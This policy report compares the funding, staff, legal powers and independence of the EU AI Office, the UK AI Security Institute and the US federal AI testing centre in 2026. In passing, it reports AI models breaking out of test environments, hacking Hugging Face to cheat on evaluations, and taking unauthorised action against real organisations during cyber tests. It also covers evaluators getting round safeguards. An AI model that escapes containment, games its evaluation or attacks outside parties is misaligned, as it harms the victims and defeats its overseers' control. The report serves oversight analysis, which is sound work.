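The number of people at the Office working on the AI Act rose from about 30 in December 2024 to 71 in the summer of 2026, or about 26 a year, if the two counts cover the same kind of work. At that pace the Office would reach 160 at about the end of 2029, as Pour Demain recommends. It would not reach Voss's target of 200 until 2031, more than five years late. Pour Demain's target is less radical than the comparison with 36 makes it sound, because the Commission could meet it by hiring at its present rate for another three and a half years.

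The Commission has replied to such criticism by pointing to the staff, partners and powers it already has. In her answer to the Parliament, Virkkunen gave the headcount and noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and that from August companies would have to answer requests and grant access to models. The Commission has since advertised the new posts. It remains unknown how many people the Commission thinks the job requires.

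The DSA team is a better test than any of these targets because it has an enforcement record. The DSA's obligations for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million (Eunews, 2026).

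That record suggests that a larger team does not lead to quick penalties. Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of direct experience enforcing competition law. The largest platforms also pay a fee towards their supervision. Even so, the Commission took years to impose fines, so if the AI Office imposes none in its first year, that alone will not prove it is understaffed.

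### The first test of enforcement

The Office's first hard case began before it had the power to pursue such cases. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on their evaluation. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

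The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

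The safety questions went to a smaller group. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), they covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, how companies follow up on the evaluators' advice, and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

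Holding informal talks with some companies instead of sending them formal requests saves staff time, but the Office risks becoming too deferential to them. Although such talks can bring out facts that a formal letter would miss, they can also leave the Office relying on what a company chooses to tell it, without the threat of a fine for misleading answers. The Commission's guidelines create a similar risk, because under them the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice and send more requests for information to those that do not.

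OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The staff therefore had enough expertise to see that the companies' accounts left important questions open. This is modest evidence of expertise, since spotting gaps in a document takes far less work than repeating a technical investigation.

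On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss models that escape control. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Stanciuc (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

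If proceedings open on that timetable, the Office will have taken four or five months from the start of its powers, similar to the DSA team's pace in its first case. By that measure it has not been slow. But Voss complained after the hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Delay from staffing and delay from the law

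The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The Commission's best answer is that some of the Act's duties apply before release. Virkkunen said in July that companies must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before putting them on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). A developer that cannot contain a model during those evaluations has arguably assessed its risks badly. People familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a company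 could reply that not every laboratory accident breaches the duty to assess risks, because otherwise the exemption would have almost no effect.

The dispute may depend on which models were involved. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, an exemption for work before release would be harder to invoke. If an escaped model was still unreleased, the Commission's case would rely much more on a broad reading of the duty to assess risks. Only a court can settle either point, though extra lawyers could strengthen the arguments.

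Some of the delay clearly came from the law's timetable. The table separates the stages and gives the likeliest cause of delay at each.

| Stage | What happened | Likeliest cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| July to 2 August 2026 | The incidents came to light, but the Office could not compel answers | Powers not yet in force |
| 2 to 24 August | The Office prepared and sent its first requests | Little delay |
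| Late August to mid-October | The Office found the voluntary documents insufficient and sent requests about the incidents | Unclear; staffing may have contributed |
| Mid-October to December | The companies replied, and the Office assessed the replies | Disputed law, the companies' own time to reply, and perhaps staffing |
| 2027 | The EU expects its expanded capacity to evaluate models to be ready | Shortage of evaluation capacity |

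More staff could not have shortened the first stage. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, even later than the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure also takes time because the Office must find a company's information insufficient before it can evaluate a model, unless the scientific panel raises an alert.

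The autumn is harder to judge. The Office had to deal with more than 30 companies, and the two units had just over two people per company. A backlog would be unsurprising, but there is no public evidence of one, such as a missed deadline or an inspection cancelled for lack of staff. The legal doubt could also explain the caution, since a regulator unsure of its jurisdiction has good reason to collect facts before opening a case it might lose.

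A shortage of specialists is most likely to show in evaluation. The Office has had the right to inspect a model's weights since August 2026, but Virkkunen said in July that the EU would still have to launch a call to boost its evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have that capacity ready by 2027. If the Office cannot reconstruct how a model escaped in the meantime, the reason will be limited capacity rather than the disputed exemption.

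Political choice is a third possible cause. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times investigation, enforcement has been hampered by tight budgets and staffing, but also by fears about Europe's competitiveness. The Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone. The Commission can order urgent interim measures even before it opens proceedings, but in December its spokesperson mentioned only requests for information.

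The delay may not reduce an eventual fine, because the maximum rises as a company's turnover grows. But developers continue to test new models during a slow investigation, and they don't know what the Act requires of them in those tests until the Commission or a court decides whether the exemption covers an escape.

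## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does the kind of testing that the EU expects to be ready to do in 2027, but it has no legal power to make developers cooperate. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the best-funded of the public testing institutes. DSIT (2026) reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

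### Money

In mid-2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million a year, or about $89 million. That is roughly 60% more than the EU AI Office's reported budget, but AISI does not spend all of it on testing. It also advises ministers, researches ways to make models safer and runs a grants programme worth more than £15 million.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not specify the period it covers. If the current £66 million a year continues, AISI's annual total would be £186 million with the new money spent in one year, £106 million with it spread over three years, and £96 million over four.

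According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This figure is easy to mistake for AISI's budget, but AISI's £120 million is less than a quarter of it.

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This is the total value of national programmes that AISI shares with other users, so it is not comparable with an annual budget. Public chips are of limited use for testing closed models, which normally run on their developers' machines. To test one, AISI needs the developer's permission and may have to pay for access.

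### Staff and pay

In March, Rosa Del Mar (2026), summarising an interview with AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, put the institute's staff at about 200, including roughly 100 technical experts. The total was up about a third from just over 150 in late 2024. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), still described the technical staff as "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. AISI's technical staff is at least two and a half times the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

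AISI pays more than the ordinary civil service by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range, about $195,000, is well above the $120,000 that the EU AI Office advertised in 2025, but less than half of Anthropic's average cash cost per employee. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary, but not of the allowance, into each employee's pension. Someone whose £100,000 package was half salary and half allowance would therefore receive a pension contribution of about £14,500.

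Government pay limits, as well as AISI's budget, restrict the salaries it can offer. Matching Anthropic's average cash pay for 100 technical staff would cost about £34 million a year, which AISI could cover from a budget of £106 million if the government allowed such salaries. Matching the shares as well would raise the cost to about £95 million, leaving about £11 million for everything else.

Several of AISI's leaders came from AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. There is no public count of staff who have left AISI for developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI mostly gains expertise from the industry or trains people for it.

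Hiring and using experts is difficult for reasons besides pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff, and long security checks that can prevent experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI's leaders. It waited almost two months for a response, which proposed a date when the committee's members were away. The delay may mean that AISI is overstretched, or only that it gave the request a low priority.

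### How the computing budget changes the result

AI models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. When evaluators ask an AI agent to break into a test computer, it writes a command, reads the result and tries again, using tokens at each step. To control costs, evaluators set a token limit and count any attempt that reaches it as a failure. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much that limit affects test results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods in detail.

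The cyber part of the study used 71 short tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, and one long simulated attack with 32 stages, called The Last Ones. The study tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on the short tasks, and five on the long one. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million on the long one. The software showed the agent whether it had succeeded but gave no credit for partial progress. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to hold, a summary replaced the older parts.

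One long attempt also reveals what a shorter test would have found. For a budget of t tokens, the success rate is:

S(t) = attempts that succeed within t tokens ÷ all attempts

This rate can rise but never fall as t grows, so too small a budget can only make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

The models solved about 8% of the short tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the results understate what they can do. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

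AISI also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The figures below are for cyber tasks.

| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Time horizon at the current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
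| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 4.7 months | about 3 months |

The 3-month figure is a rough calculation from AISI's finding that the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger computing budget. The 4.7-month figure comes from earlier AISI research, which used the smaller budget and warned that it might understate what models could do. Even the best-funded testing institute had published an estimate that changed substantially when it used a larger budget.

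Small token budgets distort results because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that doubling the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens an agent needs by between about 1.6 and 2. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that would worry a government most. Results vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

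Larger budgets matter much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five further tests, with budgets above those that evaluators typically use:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
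| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for those tests. When AISI started from a budget of 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance by about 25%. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. That makes cyber testing unusually sensitive to the evaluator's budget.

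An earlier AISI study with the security firm Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reported in March 2026 that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which any of the overseers could afford.

The cost rises steeply beyond that. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In an Epoch AI test, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At the highest price per attempt in AISI's March study, a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and the same 355 attempts would cost up to $426,000 per model. Testing ten models a year this way for cyber risks alone would cost up to $4.3 million, about 5% of AISI's £66 million. A poorer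 institute would have to use fewer tasks, fewer attempts or a lower limit.

A lower token limit could change a decision about safety. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold for dangerous abilities. An overseer that could afford only the smaller test might repeat a developer's mistake and confirm its reassuring result, so the independent check would have little value. Publishing the token budget alongside the score would at least let others see the problem. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is developing ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones.

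Realistic tests also need people to watch them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, and some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. A testing institute therefore has to pay for security staff and safe test environments as well as tokens and evaluators.

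### Access that developers can withdraw

AISI sees models before release because developers agree to show them. DSIT says it has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers access to try to defeat the companies' safeguards. AISI said the work was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

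Under this arrangement, a developer has considerable influence over what AISI can test and when. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of its Mythos Preview model, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. If Anthropic had provided only the earlier version, AISI's published findings would have described a weaker model. A regulator with the EU AI Office's powers could have demanded the later version.

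A foreign government can also obstruct the institute's testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Read literally, the order would cover British testers even if Anthropic wanted to work with them. British law could not fully solve this problem, because a company in the United States would still have to obey its own government.

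The main argument that voluntary access compromises AISI is that an institute that needs an invitation to test a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, or to deliver it in private. Helping developers improve their products may also lead staff to see those companies as partners. AISI's leaders share a professional background with the people they examine, which is one of the conditions under which Kwak expects regulators to adopt an industry's views.

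The strongest reply is that AISI learns things it could not learn from outside, and that companies act on them. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI was working with the companies on their safeguards during that period, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to AISI. The testers still found some way round the safeguards of every system.

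Voluntary access is better than none. Without access, an institute would keep its independence but would have to wait for a model's release, when a warning would come too late to prevent the first harm. Compulsory access may be no better than voluntary access if a legal right to test makes developers less open. They could do only what the law requires and stop volunteering the informal explanations that help testers understand a model. But legal powers and voluntary disclosure can coexist, since the EU's power to demand documents did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from volunteering some about their July incidents.

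Credits for using AI models create a more direct financial tie. In October 2026 the Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits, so the companies' contribution could be twice the government's and three times AISI's annual funding. Google DeepMind is also a partner, but the Treasury did not list it as a source of credits.

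The gift is smaller than its face value because the credits pay only for the donor's own models, at prices the donor sets, and may cost the company much less to supply. They also encourage the lab to build its tools around those models, which would make switching expensive when the credits run out.

The lab is separate from AISI, and its job is to monitor biological threats rather than to evaluate its donors' models, so the credits are much less troubling than a payment to AISI would be. Still, ministers who rely on two companies for a prized new laboratory might hesitate to regulate them or to publish an embarrassing test result. A simple safeguard would be to keep AISI's staff and publication decisions separate from any negotiation over credits.

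None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Evidence of capture might include a critical report that AISI delayed after a company objected, or milder findings about developers that gave more access. AISI has published unwelcome findings about the industry as a whole and has disclosed mistakes of its own. It would be a harder test of AISI's independence to warn publicly against releasing a particular model when it needs the developer's cooperation.

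### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors remained highly uncertain. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

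The warning applies to AISI's own work as well as the companies'. If the techniques for controlling more capable models are unproven, a tester can report that a model is dangerous but has much weaker grounds for declaring one safe. More staff and computing power would help AISI find dangerous abilities sooner, but would not give it the power to delay a release.

Burnham's response left cooperation voluntary. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but he did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

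Ministers had earlier declined to commit to compulsory testing. Asked in April about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan replied that regulation should mostly apply where people use AI, and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". That month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

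In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with the early factory laws, which achieved little because Britain had no inspectorate to enforce them until 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain has done the reverse with AISI, hiring the experts before passing a law for them to enforce.

AISI's workload is growing. It has to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. So part of the extra £120 million may go on new duties rather than deeper tests of each model.

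## The US federal centre for testing AI models

The US government's main centre for testing frontier models has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and neither body can make a company cooperate. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

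According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments. The centre therefore has to both test American companies' models and promote those companies' interests, and these duties could conflict if a model does badly in a test.

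### The budget

Congress allocated $10 million to the centre for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. That equalled its funding in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

The $10 million is part of NIST's larger budget for AI research and measurement. In an April letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations put that budget at $55 million. The other $45 million is not for the centre, because NIST (2026) divides its AI programme between the centre and its much older Information Technology Laboratory.

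The centre also has a temporary $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. This brings the centre's resources for 2026 to about $15 million.

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the proposed budget at $28 million. Inflation probably explains the difference. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but about $0.9 million of that covers rising costs and the other $16.1 million is new money for the centre.

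By mid-June, the House and Senate had not agreed on a budget. A House version gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million in total, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested. On 8 November, more than five weeks into fiscal 2027, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, so the centre had apparently not received the increase.

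The extra money would pay for 34 more posts, along with contracts and equipment. NIST expected to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. That is about $4 million per additional published evaluation, although the money would also pay for tests whose results stay within government.

### Staff and pay

NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff, but gives no separate figure for the centre. Both numbers are statistical estimates, because many NIST scientists divide their time between projects. The centre's staff can be roughly estimated from the salaries NIST plans for its new specialists, mostly $143,913 or $169,279. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads, which gives a cost of about $260,000 to $305,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 33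 to 39 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. The 34 extra posts would therefore roughly double its staff.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six small teams at the centre, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and states that none is hiring. A shortage of money could explain this, but so could the wider shrinking of NIST. CyberScoop reported early in 2026 that NIST had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office. The Information Technology Laboratory alone lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289.

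Federal law also limits what the centre can pay. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a post for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200. The top of that range matched the ordinary federal limit for 2025, which rose to $197,200 in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The limit affects experienced staff most. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pay table for Dallas, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the three highest steps of the top grade all pay $197,200.

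A few senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, according to the Federal Register. IFP thinks the centre will need such exceptions to compete for research leaders, but even the $228,000 maximum is about half of what Anthropic pays an average employee in cash and benefits.

The ordinary US pay limit is almost the same as the top of the British institute's usual range, about $195,000. Pay limits therefore can't explain why the British institute has about 200 staff and the American centre probably has a few dozen. The difference in budget explains it much better. Higher pay might help the centre recruit the most sought-after researchers, but with a budget of only $10 million it would then have to employ fewer people.

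### The events of 2026

The centre lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns was dismissed in April (ABC News) after less than a week in the job (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Officials gave no reason (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

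The administration dismissed Burns, who had barely started, and the centre's small budget is a poor explanation for that decision. The dismissal was easy because no statute establishes the centre or protects its head. Fall's reasons for resigning are less clear, and he might have left over money, political interference or something unrelated to either. Frequent changes of director would make recruitment and long projects harder even if Congress doubled the budget.

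The end of published evaluations looks much more like a political choice. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked it to let publication continue where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd noted that an executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

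The centre published at least one assessment after the Journal's report. Its website carries one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the report, on 16 June. The order may have taken effect later, or it may have allowed reports on foreign models. By November, however, ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

National security is a possible reason for this decision, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. But this would justify withholding methods and technical details more readily than every score or general finding. Protecting American companies from bad publicity is another possible motive, though there is no direct evidence for it. The law also played a part, since no statute obliged the centre to publish. Lack of money does not explain the decision, because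 the administration's own budget request had set aside $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations, and a finished report costs little to release.

Publication matters especially for a body that cannot fine companies, because its main way to penalise them is to tell customers, investors and legislators what it found. If it cannot publish its findings, it may deter few broken promises even if it detects them all.

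White House control over the centre grew in stages. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

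The centre's formal reporting line may not have changed. NIST's careers page still lists the centre as reporting to NIST's director, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee, because there may be no published order stating who can change or suppress a finding.

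A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason for the move. Supporters also argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. But any extra money would have to come from outside Kratsios's office. The office has a budget of only $8 million and 33 full-time posts, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

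Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The evidence so far does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that companies asked for the new arrangement or for the end of publication. The evidence does show political control, which could harm or help the industry depending on who is in power. The administration had also asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget while cutting NIST's quantum research by about a third, so it was apparently not trying to close the centre by cutting its funding.

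### Who wants a larger centre

Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", short spells of government service. This suits people who want to serve without giving up a career in industry, but it would also make staff movement between government and industry part of the centre's design.

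Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, replied that the centre would eventually need nearly $100 million a year. His bill to write the centre into law, H.R. 9363, provides only $20 million. When the committee considered the bill in June, Obernolte had proposed raising the figure to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, and the committee approved the bill unanimously. Disagreement between the parties was therefore not the main obstacle there.

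In a more detailed estimate, IFP added up the cost of the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the centre and concluded that doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year. A limited version, with basic tests and little work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The budget request almost matches the cost of the limited version, but the administration prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

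IFP's estimate may allow too little for computing. It sets computing costs at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of the $84 million. Cyber tests of ten models with a billion tokens per attempt could cost up to $4.3 million a year, which is most of that $6 million and more than two-fifths of the centre's present $10 million.

The table compares each sum with the rough estimate of $340 million a year for Anthropic's safety staff. Anthropic is only one of the developers whose models the centre tests.

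| Budget or proposal | Amount a year ($ million) | Share of Anthropic's estimated safety staff costs |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation for fiscal 2026 | 10 | 3% |
| Allocation and technology fund loan | 15 | 4% |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 | 6% |
| IFP's limited centre | 26 | 8% |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 | 8% |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | 84 | 25% |
| Obernolte's estimate | 100 | 29% |

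Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, used the $100 million figure in a broader draft law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorise that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget.

The draft would also let the centre raise money outside the annual budget by charging fees to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to the private auditors it would license. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and the director could spend them without further approval from Congress. This would protect the centre from budget cuts but make it depend on the companies it examines, a common problem with proposals for industry-funded regulators.

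The draft would also let the commerce secretary hire technical staff outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. It would remove the limit of 15 on specialists NIST can appoint under an existing special hiring power. These changes would help with recruitment, but no federal salary could match the shares that developers offer.

The draft would do less for the centre's independence. The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the law would not have saved Burns's job. The draft would also give the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The possibility that White House officials could control what the centre concludes or releases is therefore a greater problem in the present arrangement than access to the White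 House.

Under the draft, the centre would review audits of developers and could refer suspected violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. But another clause would bar every level of government from regulating an activity using information about it that companies share with the centre. The draft does not explain how to reconcile these provisions. A company could argue that its audit results fall under the ban, and the centre would need lawyers as well as evaluators to contest that. The information would also stay secret unless the company agreed to its release. The section on the centre would expire after three years, which could discourage specialists from leaving secure jobs to join.

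### Why a developer might favour a stronger tester

OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Companies rarely ask for closer examination of their own products, and they can have both public-spirited and self-interested reasons to do so.

The public-spirited explanation is that the government knows things developers do not. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know which details would help someone build a weapon, and much of that knowledge is secret. A well-funded centre could use it to design better tests. Developers also have reason to worry about one another's models. A disaster caused by one model could damage public trust in all developers, and no company can inspect a rival's unreleased models.

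OpenAI could also gain commercially. A favourable government test may reassure customers, and the centre's published criticism of Chinese models helps American companies compete with them. Funding a testing institute is also much cheaper for a developer than submitting to a regulator. Even if Anthropic alone paid $100 million a year in fees, that would be about 0.14% of its operating expenses at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In return, developers might hope to persuade Congress that federal testing makes state rules unnecessary. The draft Great American AI Act would both enlarge the centre and bring the regulation of model development under federal law.

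Under Stigler's theory, a demanding testing programme could also protect the large companies that asked for it, because they can easily afford the staff to deal with it, while smaller rivals may struggle. But voluntary testing offers little such protection, and the draft's fees apply only to large developers. This explanation would be stronger if developers pushed for compulsory tests that every new competitor had to pay for.

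Both explanations are compatible with a request for more money, so OpenAI's position alone doesn't show which is right. A developer would reveal more about its motives by supporting powers that could hurt it, such as compulsory access to its models before release or publication of findings without its consent. OpenAI's president has backed Leading the Future, which lends some support to the self-interested explanation, although his political donations do not necessarily reflect the company's policy. The motive matters less if the centre is competent and the company does not control its staff or findings.

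### The voluntary pact of September 2026

After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did. Companies had also made voluntary promises under President Biden, but those included sharing details of their models with the new testing centre and following government guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

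The centre is the obvious body to monitor the pact because it already has agreements with developers and tests some models before release. But checking the companies' conduct would be a different job from testing their models. Monitors would need a precise list of promises, access to accident records, and a way to learn about models that companies use internally and never release. If a company polices itself, it decides what to look for and what to report. This is an extreme form of the deference problem, because the government may not even receive an evaluation to accept or reject.

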